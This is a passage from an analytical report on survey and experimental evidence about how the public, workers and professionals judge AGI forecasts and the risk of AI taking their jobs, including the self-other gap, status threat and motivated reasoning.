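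YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals at particular tasks, and how it will compare in a decade. The table shows the share of respondents who rated AI at least as good as the professionals.

| Task | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
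| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |

These people expected ten years of progress to make little difference except in driving, where the share rises by 12 points. Only a third thought AI would run a business as well as people do by 2036. Yet six months earlier, half of Bryson Gillette's respondents had expected expert-level AI within two years. The description they read included managing a company's strategy and carrying out multi-year plans without human help. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

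Most people have probably never needed to work out when AGI will arrive, so their answers depend on how the question is worded. They accept the general claim that AI will surpass humans but doubt it when the question names a specific job. They have largely accepted the forecasts without working out the consequences, particularly for themselves. Similarly, far fewer Americans fear for their own jobs than for jobs in general.

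### Do people with more to lose believe less?

Bryson Gillette also asked how advanced AI would develop, or whether technical limits or governments would prevent it. Overall, 75% thought expert-level AI would be developed and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%.

The difference by age fits the idea that stakes determine belief, but the difference by income does not. People aged 55 and over, who are near or past retirement, were more likely than younger adults to expect expert-level AI (79% compared with 72%). But people in households with at least $100,000 a year were more likely to expect it than people in households with less than $50,000 (82% compared with 67%), even though high earners have larger salaries at risk.

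Neither comparison isolates the effect of people's stakes, because the groups also differ in other ways. Knowledge of AI made a larger difference than age or income. Of the people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who scored badly. High earners may know more about AI, and may also have savings that make the prospect less frightening.

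The Swedish results suggest another way stakes could matter. The largest group, 47% of the sample, expected medical breakthroughs, but only 21% of its members expected mass unemployment. Respondents with higher education had 1.69 times the odds of belonging to this group rather than the worried one. Educated Swedes may have good reasons for optimism, including jobs that AI is more likely to help with than take over. But someone protecting a comfortable position could reach the same view by believing in the technology and doubting only the part of the forecast that threatens them.

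### The Menon and Zhang experiment

Bryson Gillette's questionnaire asked respondents for a timeline but also gave them a short one. Before the questions on superhuman AI, respondents read that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Few respondents agreed that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. But because everyone read the same description, the survey can't show how they would have answered without it.

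In a March 2024 experiment, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that, according to experts, progress in machine learning and robotics could let machines take over many kinds of work, including programming, nursing, teaching and legal clerical work. The texts differed only in the year this "transformative AI" would arrive, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group, a control, saw no date.

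Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies including limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone). Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people tend to think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. The theory suggests that an earlier date might make the danger feel more real.

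According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's paper in *The Journal of Politics*, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies studied. Taken together, the three groups that had read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy views were no different. UC Merced's press release, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), calls the increase in concern modest and says participants' estimates of when automation would arrive changed little.

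The press release also says that only the 2060 date, taken alone, raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a date two years away. This is weak evidence that early dates alarm people less, because one group can reach statistical significance while two others fall just short, without any real difference among the three. In the direct comparison, which is more informative, people who read that AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off.

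Finding no effect of the date makes a large effect unlikely, but the experiment had too few people to rule out a small one. If the groups were equal, each had 610 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, but would usually miss a difference of 4. Combining the three forecast groups lowers the detectable difference to about 6.5 points, which may be why an effect on concern appeared only when they were combined.

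Participants could have had several reasons for reacting little to the 2026 date. Some may already have expected something similar, as the AIMS respondents seemed to a year earlier. Others may not have believed the forecast, and they would have been right, since AI had not replaced the country's teachers and nurses when 2026 arrived.

A motivated reader would have behaved in much the same way. The nearest date is the most threatening to someone with a job, so it gives the strongest reason to look for flaws. The farthest date threatens few people's own careers, because anyone older than about 30 in 2024 could expect to have retired by 2060. Greater worry about 2060 is therefore equally consistent with people being less defensive about remote threats and with their finding remote dates more plausible. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the experts.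 To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to ask about that and compare workers with people who had already retired.

The policy result holds under either explanation. Even people who became more worried did not ask for more help from the government. Menon and Zhang cite earlier research in which making a risk feel closer also did not increase support for measures against it. A person can think AI will take jobs and still consider a universal basic income too expensive. Others may already have favoured retraining, whatever the date.

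### How opinion has moved since

Americans' expectations about jobs did change over the next two years. In August 2024, five months after the experiment, 64% told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By June 2026 the figure was 71%, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while the share who thought AI would make little difference fell from 14% to 10% and the share who weren't sure fell from 16% to 14%. Pew asked the same question both times, so wording can't explain the change.

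In December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38% of Americans said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. By August 2023 the share had risen to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every Pew survey since, even as forecasters repeatedly changed their dates and more people came to expect job losses.

Direct experience of losing work probably explains little of the rise in expected job losses. In YouGov's spring survey, 74% said that neither they nor anyone they knew had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI, and another 13% weren't sure. The remaining 13% or so reported a case, but only 2% said it had happened to them. Many of those who reported a case presumably expected job losses beforehand.

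Use of AI tools seems more closely related to people's general outlook on AI than to their view of its effect on jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from June and July. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% thought its effect on the country over ten years would be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more. Heavy users were about as worried about employment as non-users, with 57% and 58% respectively expecting a negative effect, so concern about jobs was not limited to people unfamiliar with the tools.

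In the same survey, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area had risen from 49% in February and March to 61% four months later, across the full samples. It rose among Republicans as well as Democrats, so it wasn't just one party following its leaders. Among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed both times, views of AI's overall effect did not shift significantly. Annenberg did not establish why opposition to data centres rose. A data centre is more definite to oppose than a date for transformative AI, because it needs land and electricity at a known site, and the people nearby may get a say in whether it goes ahead.

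News is another possible explanation for the change Pew found, but a single experiment is poorly suited to detecting its effect. Menon and Zhang measured people's reactions once, immediately after one short text. Suppose one new report about AI and work persuades one person in 100 that jobs will disappear, an effect too small for their experiment to detect. If people came across such a report every three months, and each had the same lasting effect, the total from August 2024 to June 2026 would be about 7 points, as large as the change Pew found. The effect of a single message can also fade within a week, in which case an experiment of this kind would overstate its importance.

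Pew's surveys have the opposite weakness. They show how much opinion changed over two years, but too much happened in that time to tell whether forecasts, products or news of layoffs caused the change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that little research has examined whether people update their beliefs about AI risk when they hear the arguments. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The audience chose to attend, and without a comparison group it is hard to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked the same questions twice.

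A better study would follow several thousand people for a year or more and send a random half of them regular, accurate news about AI forecasts. If researchers recorded each person's job, savings and years to retirement at the start, they could also see whether those with the most to lose were the slowest to change their minds.

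## Livelihoods: why people expect AI to take other people's jobs

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most of those in work aren't worried about their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 70% of whom thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Of the 800 who had jobs, 30% were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. This difference is the self-other gap. A gap of this size can arise even when nobody is deceiving themselves, so we need other evidence to show that workers are biased.

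### The gap in the polls

This gap existed before today's chatbots. Gallup surveyed 3,297 adults by post in the autumn of 2017 and published the results in 2018. Of those with jobs, 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, while 23% worried about losing their own.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the share expecting fewer job opportunities at 56% in April 2025 and the share concerned about their own jobs at 21%. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at the university, called this gap the "Workforce Paradox". Over the next eleven months, the first share rose by 14 points and the second by 9. Concern about one's own job had hardly changed before then, from 24% in May 2023 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Workers' confidence about their own jobs, whatever its source, can therefore weaken within a year.

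Quinnipiac asked all adults about job opportunities but asked only workers about their own jobs. That difference doesn't explain the gap between the two answers, because 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities.

The wording of the question about one's own job matters much more. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*, report a Gallup poll of 23,717 workers from February 2026. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covers 1,309 workers polled in June, and Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) covers a poll of the general American public, also from June.

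| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, June 2026 | They worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | 30% |
| Gallup, in O'Brien and Sanders, February 2026 | New technology is very or somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years | 18% |
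| Ipsos, June 2026 | AI will replace their job | 6% |

A worker who thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, Gallup that she isn't likely to lose it, and Ipsos that AI won't replace her. The Reuters figure is higher partly because the question covers more people. If 30% of workers are worried, and one partner's worry is unrelated to the other's, 51% of couples in which both partners work include at least one worried person.

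### What the two figures allow

Suppose every worker expects AI to eliminate a tenth of all jobs and thinks there is a 10% chance that hers will be among them. All of them will tell a pollster that there will be fewer jobs but that they expect to keep their own. The self-other gap is then 100 points, although nobody has made a mistake, since 90% of them will keep their jobs if the forecast comes true.

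If workers agree on what share of jobs will disappear, their answers are consistent as a group when that share equals the average chance they give of losing their own jobs. Testing this requires asking workers for both percentages, and the polls in the table asked for neither. In Gallup's February poll, the 18% who thought they were likely to lose their jobs might have put the chance at 60%, and everyone else might have put it at 5%, for an average of about 15%. Those answers would be consistent if the same workers expected 15% of all jobs to disappear within five years. If they expected 40% to disappear, they would be making an exception for themselves.

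Quinnipiac's question was also about job *opportunities*, which can shrink without anyone losing a job. If firms stop recruiting, people looking for their first job suffer, but people who already have one may not notice. This could be why Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most likely to expect fewer opportunities (81%), while those with jobs were no more worried about losing them than other workers were (26%).

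The larger the expected losses, the fewer workers can reasonably expect to be exceptions. If workers expect half of all jobs or fewer to disappear, it is possible that none of them should think their own job will probably go. If they expect 60% to disappear, at least 20% of them have to think theirs probably will. This minimum applies when those 20% are certain they will lose their jobs and everyone else puts their own chance at exactly half. If workers expect 90% of jobs to disappear, the minimum is 80%. In general, when the expected share of losses *q* is above one half, the minimum is 2*q* − 1.

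The self-other gap is therefore weak evidence of bias if respondents are thinking of modest job losses, as many may be. It would be strong evidence among people who expected AI to displace nearly everyone. Not everyone who expects AGI expects that, since employers may keep people in jobs that AI could do, as Ruth expects in her own case.

### Do workers underestimate their exposure?

A better test of bias compares workers' beliefs with a measure of how exposed their jobs are. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports a survey of 3,012 German workers in May and June 2022. Each worker estimated what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation machines could do. The paper compares these estimates with a database from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, for which experts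 had judged whether existing technology could fully automate each task.

About two-thirds of workers (67.5%) guessed too low, 21.4% guessed too high, and the rest came within five percentage points. In occupations where machines could do less than half of the tasks, the median guess was 20% and the median in the database was 25%. In the more exposed occupations, the median guess was 30% and the database figure was 75%.

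Either denial or ignorance could explain why workers in the most exposed occupations underestimated their exposure the most. If every worker guessed 30% regardless of occupation, those in exposed occupations would be far too low and those in safe occupations slightly too high, even though no one's stake had affected their guess. The real guesses were not very different, as their correlation with the database was only 0.2. Workers in exposed occupations were also a little less confident in their answers, so some may have known they were guessing.

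If most people didn't know what software could already do, that could also explain why their guesses were too low on average. Comparing the guesses of working and recently retired accountants would help show whether having a stake lowered the guesses further.

Another limitation is that the database measures technical feasibility rather than the risk of losing a job. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers that used the same measure, warns against treating it as a forecast of job losses. According to the database, machines could do 100% of an administrative employee's core tasks, yet people were still working in that occupation in 2022. An administrative employee who guessed 30% underestimated the technology but may have judged her job security well. Still, earlier research found that the measure helps predict employment growth. The measure reflects the technology of 2019, and the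 survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out.

Lergetporer and colleagues then told a random group of workers the database figure for their occupation. These workers scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the others on an index of concern about their professional future, roughly enough to move a worker from the median to the 54th percentile. In the more exposed occupations, the information also raised workers' stated chance of taking further training by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6%. It had almost no effect on that chance in the less exposed occupations.

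So workers did not simply reject the bad news, although it raised their concern only a little given how far off many of their guesses had been. Some may have discounted the figure because it was unwelcome. Others may have reasoned that if machines could already do three-quarters of their tasks and they still had a job, the figure was not much of a threat. Comparing them with the workers who had guessed too high, and so received good news, could show whether people accept good news more readily than bad. But the sample was too small even to establish whether workers whose guesses were further off reacted more strongly.

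### Too hopeful about themselves, or too gloomy about everyone else?

Another survey suggests that workers worry *more* than they should. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) report on a survey of 5,147 working-age Americans and Germans in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and over a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years. Arntz and colleagues point out that researchers considered a smaller share of workers to be at high risk over the next ten or twenty years. One such estimate, from 2016, was about 9% in the United States and 12% in Germany.

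This is more compatible with the German study than it seems. A person can underestimate what machines can do and still fear unemployment more than the risk estimates justify. A worker can also be concerned without expecting to lose her income, since a one in ten chance of losing it is good reason for concern.

Arntz and colleagues also offer an explanation of the gap between workers' concern for their own jobs and for other people's that doesn't assume they are in denial. Workers' concern about their own jobs was closely related to the kind of job they had, but their concern about unemployment in general was not, and the two concerns were only weakly correlated. In the United States, people on the left were more worried about general unemployment than people on the right. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, also measured workers' sense of their own exposure separately from their views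 of AI's effect on society. People seem to judge their own prospects by what they know about their work, and other people's by what they have heard about the economy.

People may expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own because they are too pessimistic about everyone else. Arntz and colleagues told a randomly chosen group about a study in which industrial robots had not reduced total employment. This lowered the group's concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, which suggests that some of the pessimism came from not knowing the research. But findings about past robots don't show whether people are too pessimistic about AI, and forecasters who expect transformative AI would say the reassurance is misleading.

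The most direct way to test workers' confidence is to compare their predictions with their later employment records. Gallup could do this by contacting its February 2026 respondents again in 2031, because they made a prediction about the next five years. A 2021 study cited by Lergetporer and colleagues gives some reason to expect overconfidence, since it found that job seekers were too optimistic about finding work. But workers could be wrong about AI without being biased if progress surprised everyone, so a fair comparison would include outsiders' forecasts for the same occupations, made at the same time. If workers had been more hopeful than equally informed outsiders and wrong more often, they would probably have been biased.

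### Who is confident

In a June survey for Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group, Ipsos questioned 1,533 Americans who had a job or wanted one. Of these, 67% thought AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, while 30% thought it would free workers from repetitive tasks. According to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), people at all levels of income and education gave similar answers.

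High and low earners differed much more about their own jobs. Four in ten workers earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of those earning less than $50,000. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 5% of high earners and 10% of those earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace them. The difference by race was larger, with 4% of white workers and 12% of Black workers expecting to be replaced. High earners thus shared the general view of AI's effect on workers but were more hopeful about their own jobs.

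In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 32% of white-collar workers and 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs. If the people with the largest salaries to lose were in denial because of those salaries, we would also expect office workers to be relatively unworried about technology that writes and analyses. In Gallup's 2017 survey, blue-collar workers were more worried than white-collar workers, by 26% to 19%. At that time, people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs most often named construction and manufacturing as the industries that would lose jobs first, and only 9% named law and public policy. Worry seems to have shifted towards office workers as the technology moved into their kind of work, although the two pollsters asked different questions and the difference in Quinnipiac's poll is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

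Income also made little difference to concern in Quinnipiac's poll, except at the very top. In every group with a household income below $200,000, 30–32% were concerned, compared with 21% above that, where there were probably few respondents. Low earners' answers also depend on the question. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports a survey of 3,048 such workers, and the majority in its headline is far larger than the 10% who told Ipsos that AI would replace them. Workers can see AI as a threat and still think they will probably keep their jobs.

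Alternatively, high earners may be better informed. About half of those earning at least $100,000 used AI at work a few times a month or more, compared with a quarter or fewer of those earning under $50,000. Regular users have seen the tools make mistakes and may know which parts of their job AI can't do. But in Gallup's February poll, workers whose employer had adopted AI were more likely than average to expect their job to disappear (23% compared with 18%), perhaps because their jobs were in more danger.

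The simplest explanation is that many high earners expect to gain from AI because they already do. In the same Gallup poll, about seven in ten leaders who used AI said it had made them more efficient, compared with just over half of users who didn't manage anyone. In the Ipsos survey of the public, 51% also expected the gains from AI at work to go only or mostly to owners and executives, while 6% expected them to go to workers.

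Such hopes may be reasonable for today's tools but a poor guide to transformative AI. A lawyer may earn more because AI drafts her letters, but she would have to compete with a system that could do her whole job. Ipsos didn't ask workers what would happen to them if AI could do all their tasks at a lower cost. That question would distinguish workers who doubt that such a system is coming from those who expect it and still think they would keep their jobs.

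### What people said about ChatGPT

Unlike survey respondents, people on social media choose whether to speak at all. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT in the two months after its release in November 2022. They used a language model to classify each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and it agreed with a human coder on 87% of a sample of 500. They also used the model to infer occupations from Twitter profiles, which worked for about 494,000 of the 1.6 million users. They then used an American database of occupations to determine how much skill in writing, programming and mathematics each occupation required.

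For each additional unit of writing skill that people's occupations required, the odds that they posted a positive tweet rather than a neutral one were about 10% lower. For each additional unit of mathematical skill, the odds were about 9% higher. People in programming jobs joined the discussion earlier than people in writing jobs. The discussion became less favourable over that winter, mainly because newcomers were more sceptical than early users, rather than because people changed their minds.

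Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that people's positions reflected their economic interests. Occupation did predict what people said, but it is less clear that self-interest was the reason. ChatGPT could write both code and prose, so programmers also had reason to feel threatened, yet they were among the first to adopt it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues acknowledge that the division was mainly between technical and text-based work, not between more and less exposed workers. Writers also had ethical objections. When a Twitter user announced in December 2022 that he had published a children's book made with AI tools, authors, editors and art directors criticised him over artistic integrity as well as the value of their work. Twitter users are also not typical of their professions, and the study can't show what caused their opinions.

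Even if self-interest did influence the tweets, they showed whether people liked ChatGPT, not whether they believed it could replace anyone. An illustrator who attacks an AI tool because she expects it to take her commissions believes the forecast and thinks it applies to her. The classifier would have marked her tweet as negative, along with one from an illustrator who thought the tool was useless.

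## Status and professional identity

Even if the state guaranteed an illustrator's income for life, she could still lose her reputation for doing something few others can, and with it part of her sense of who she is. The same goes for surgeons, judges and senior officials. If those losses matter to them, they have a motive to doubt forecasts of transformative AI even when their income is secure. There is good evidence that professionals notice this threat, but hardly any that noticing it makes them doubt the forecasts.

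### The steps of the argument

The argument depends on four claims:

1. A professional's standing depends on a skill that few other people have.
2. If the forecast came true, the skill would become common, because anyone could get the same work from a machine.
3. The professional realises this.
4. Realising it makes her less likely to believe the forecast.

A profession's standing depends partly on how scarce its skills are. Chess programs have been stronger than every human for about twenty years, but the world champion is still famous because people rank human players against one another. Radiologists' standing is more vulnerable because hospitals value them for reading scans correctly, which other people or machines could also do.

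If AGI is cheap and legal to use, the skill would become common almost by definition. But someone like Ruth, who expects people to keep wanting a human to be accountable for the work, can believe the forecasts without fearing for her standing.

The last claim matters most, and it rests mainly on analogy. The research on identity-protective cognition was about political parties, and Kunda's study of caffeine drinkers was about fears for their health. To apply either to a profession, we need to know how much its members care about their standing at work and what they believe about AI.

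### What people value in their work

The best data on the first question come from Jacobs's survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four countries in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Workers rated the importance of pay and benefits, purpose and learning, companionship and belonging, and "social status or recognition from others". Jacobs grouped 6,224 of them by what they valued most.

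| Country | People surveyed | Pay | The work itself | Community | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2,032 | 19% | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| India | 2,072 | 15% | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 2,052 | 32% | 34% | 24% | 10% |
| United States | 2,078 | 38% | 34% | 18% | 11% |
| All four | 8,234 | 26% | 33% | 23% | 17% |

Only about one in ten workers in Britain and America put status first, and that may be an overestimate. Jacobs used a single question to identify status-driven workers, and included those who gave both status and pay the top rating. The Indian figures come from an online sample in which 77% had degrees, so they don't describe Indian workers in general.

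Far more people valued the work for its own sake, which is closer to an identity stake than to a status stake. Professionals were only somewhat more likely than craft workers to put the work itself first (38% compared with 33%), and the share hardly varied with income.

Jacobs also came close to testing whether a secure income would be enough by asking workers if they would leave their job for a guaranteed income. The offers started at 60% of their salary and rose to 120%. About three-quarters had accepted by the time the offer matched their salary, and 20% refused even the highest offer. Refusals were most common among people who valued the work itself (23%) and least common among those who worked mainly for pay (14%).

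Status-driven workers accepted lower offers to leave their jobs than other workers did. Half of them had accepted by the time the offer reached 70% of salary, while the offer had to reach 80% for half of those who worked for pay to accept, and 90% for half of those who valued the work itself. This is weak evidence against the status argument, because most status-driven workers intended to keep competing. If they lost their job and received a basic income, 55% would look for other paid work or start a business, and they were also the most confident of finding a comparable job. Jacobs' offer let people leave one job while other respected jobs still existed. AGI could take away the chance of any such job, and the offer can't show what people would accept in exchange for that. The offers were also hypothetical, and people lost nothing by refusing them.

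### Expecting to be replaced and liking AI anyway

In the same survey, 37% of workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. The share was 40% among white-collar workers and 29% among manual and service workers. Status-driven workers were more concerned about their own jobs than those motivated by pay, although the status argument implies they would be less willing to see the danger. But that comparison didn't control for age or country, and status-driven workers were younger on average and disproportionately Indian.

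Jacobs then compared these expectations with people's views on whether AI would be good or bad for their country's politics. The table gives the results in standard deviations, and higher numbers mean a more pessimistic view. The last two columns show how much more pessimistic people were for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought AI was to replace them, or in how much they thought it would harm jobs in their industry.

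| Valued most | Average view | Change with expected replacement | Change with expected harm to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +0.19 | −0.08 | +0.41 |
| The work itself | −0.02 | −0.19 | +0.54 |
| Community | −0.03 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Status | −0.16 | −0.30 | +0.48 |

People who thought AI would replace them were less pessimistic about its political effects, and this relationship was strongest among status-driven workers. It held in seven of nine broad occupational groups. One reason may be that many people don't regard replacement as a loss. Of the status-driven workers who expected AI to replace them, 54% thought it would be good for job availability in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked for pay. Familiarity may be another reason. In Denmark and India, people who used AI at work thought it more likely to automate their job but worried less about its effects on society.

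People who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were also more pessimistic about its effects on politics, especially if they valued something other than pay. Some of that relationship probably reflects a general mood, because people answered both questions by rating AI's effects from very positive to very negative. Expecting to be replaced had no clear relationship with voting for right-wing or populist parties in any group. In Britain, where Jacobs asked additional questions, community-oriented workers who expected to be replaced were more supportive of redistribution, as were status-driven workers, though less certainly. Expecting to be replaced had no clear relationship with thinking the political system is rigged.

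In these results, the people who most expected AI to take their job were often the ones who liked it, so hostility to AI can't be used as a measure of disbelief. The results are still consistent with the status argument, because people with a gloomier view of AI thought it less likely to replace them, as we would expect if dislike made the forecast harder to believe. But enthusiasts may also think AI is more capable, and a one-time survey can't separate these explanations.

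The income offers raise the same difficulty. Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them were less likely to refuse the highest offer. For each standard deviation increase in the perceived likelihood of replacement, the refusal rate was lower by about 6 percentage points among community-oriented workers, 4 among status-driven workers and those who valued the work itself, and 2 among those who worked for pay. People who are deeply attached to a job may find it hard to believe that a machine will take it. The pattern could also arise because workers who expect to lose their jobs anyway have good reason to accept a lower offer, or because the most satisfying jobs are the hardest to automate.

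### What doctors and programmers fear

*Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) reports a survey of 164 medical students and 42 experienced doctors, conducted between 2017 and 2019. Participants read about Sherlock, a fictional system based on IBM's Watson, whose recommendations agreed with those of leading cancer specialists 90% of the time. They then rated their fears of losing expert status and of losing control over patient care. Those with more of either fear were more resistant to Sherlock changing how they worked.

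Participants also rated whether such systems would matter only in the distant future and whether anyone was likely to build them. These ratings are close to a measure of disbelief, but Jussupow and colleagues used them to test when each fear mattered, not whether fear made people more doubtful. Among those who thought AI was far off, fear for their status was more strongly related to resistance, and fear of losing control was less strongly related. Thinking AI was far off therefore didn't seem to stop people from caring about a threat to their status.

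Students feared for their status more than doctors did, scoring 3.05 on a five-point scale compared with 2.38. Students had less standing to lose but more of their careers ahead of them. Jussupow and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors believe they have skills AI can't replace. That belief could come from knowing the job well, or it could be the denial that the status argument predicts.

Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, found the same difference between 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany, although the two groups expected largely similar changes from AI. Across both groups, people who felt more threatened were not significantly less likely to expect benefits such as better diagnosis. This is some evidence against the claim that feeling threatened lowers belief. But a sample of 158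 would miss a weak correlation of 0.15 about half the time, and the questions were about improvements to medical practice, not whether or when AI would match a doctor.

Both studies also measure threat by asking people what they fear, so a doctor who has persuaded herself that AI will never match her will get a low score. Suppose 100 surgeons care equally about their standing. Fifty accept the forecast and are afraid, while the other fifty have persuaded themselves that it is wrong and feel no fear. A survey would find that the most fearful surgeons were the strongest believers, and a researcher might conclude that threat doesn't cause disbelief, even though it did in half the sample. To avoid this, researchers need to measure how much people value their standing separately from their fears about AI, as Jacobs did.

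Programmers already describe AI as a threat to their professional identity. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), almost all participants spoke of AI changing their role, often by doing the work that had defined them professionally. One wondered whether he could stand behind something AI had made. Participants also worried about their future careers, so they had accepted at least part of the forecast and thought it applied to them. Practitioners in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) similarly feared becoming "AI babysitters" whose expertise no longer mattered. But *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that while some practitioners felt devalued when they handed over tasks central to their identity, others redefined their role and saw a chance to grow.

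### Refusing a tool and doubting a forecast

Most research on professional identity and AI examines whether people will use a tool. *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption* studies whether psychology staff in Britain's health service will adopt generative AI. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) relates several separate threats, including loss of status, to whether employees try AI and how deeply they use it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) examines how American workers react when AI helps them prepare a presentation. It measures only whether they intend to adopt such tools, and cautions that intentions don't show what they would do.

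What people expect AI to become can't be inferred from any of these outcomes. A psychologist may refuse an AI note-taker because she believes forecasts of transformative AI, just as the illustrator attacks an AI tool because she expects it to take her commissions. A colleague who uses the note-taker every day may not believe those forecasts.

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people who thought AI reasoned poorly tended to overrate the reasoning in human-written texts, while people who thought it reasoned well tended to overrate the reasoning in AI-written texts. One evaluator was dismayed to have preferred the AI-written text. The bias followed people's opinions of AI, but we don't know whether their own status had influenced those opinions.

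A study of retired doctors would be a better test, because they no longer have a livelihood at stake. Researchers could measure how much the doctors care about their medical reputation, then tell a random half of them about patients who prefer a human doctor even when AI is more accurate. Like the income guarantee for radiologists, this would reduce the stake without affecting the technology. If hearing about these patients led the doctors who cared most about their reputation to give an earlier date for AI matching their diagnoses, concern for their standing had probably been making their forecasts later. There appears to be no such study of doctors, lawyers, programmers, academics or artists.

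### Changing what counts

People can also protect their standing by deciding that the things AI does well were never the important part of their work. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin call a similar reaction the "AI effect". According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in their main experiment read an article on either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Compared with those who read about trees, those who read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes people think it lacks, such as personality and morality. They didn't give lower ratings to logic or language, which they thought AI shared.

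Santoro and Monin ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total, but did so before ChatGPT became popular. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found a less uniform pattern, in which some attributes came to seem less uniquely human. (This is a different Jacobs from the one who ran the survey on work.)

Workers make a similar adjustment when they present themselves to employers. PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* describes experiments in which people chose skills to mention in a cover letter. Those who had read about automation emphasised creative skills more than those who had read about competition from foreign workers. Science and engineering students who had read about automation were also more likely to choose training in creativity than in technical subjects.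 Participants seem to have acted on the warning rather than denied it.

Creativity may not protect workers from AI for long. For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks. Workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI, according to a patent-based index, with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed tasks with meeting people and building relationships. If people keep moving their pride to whatever AI can't yet do, they can accept every advance so far and still doubt AGI, because the part of the job they value most will always seem beyond AI.

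### When believing brings standing

Some people would lose standing if AGI didn't arrive. In a group that treats early belief as a sign of insight, someone without credentials can earn respect by predicting AGI early. That gives them a reason to expect it sooner than the evidence warrants, just as the surgeon has a reason to expect it later.

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the status argument in its strongest form. The writer claims that AGI will inevitably cause human extinction, and that people reject this because it conflicts with their identity or career. AI researchers, in this account, may also reject it out of professional ego. The writer credits their own acceptance to a rare ability to face unpleasant truths. The post offers no data, and it treats jokes, silence and objections about uncertainty as signs of denial, so no response from a critic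 could count against the argument. Whatever this writer's motives, people who see a belief as proof that they are unusually clear-sighted would lose that distinction by changing their minds.

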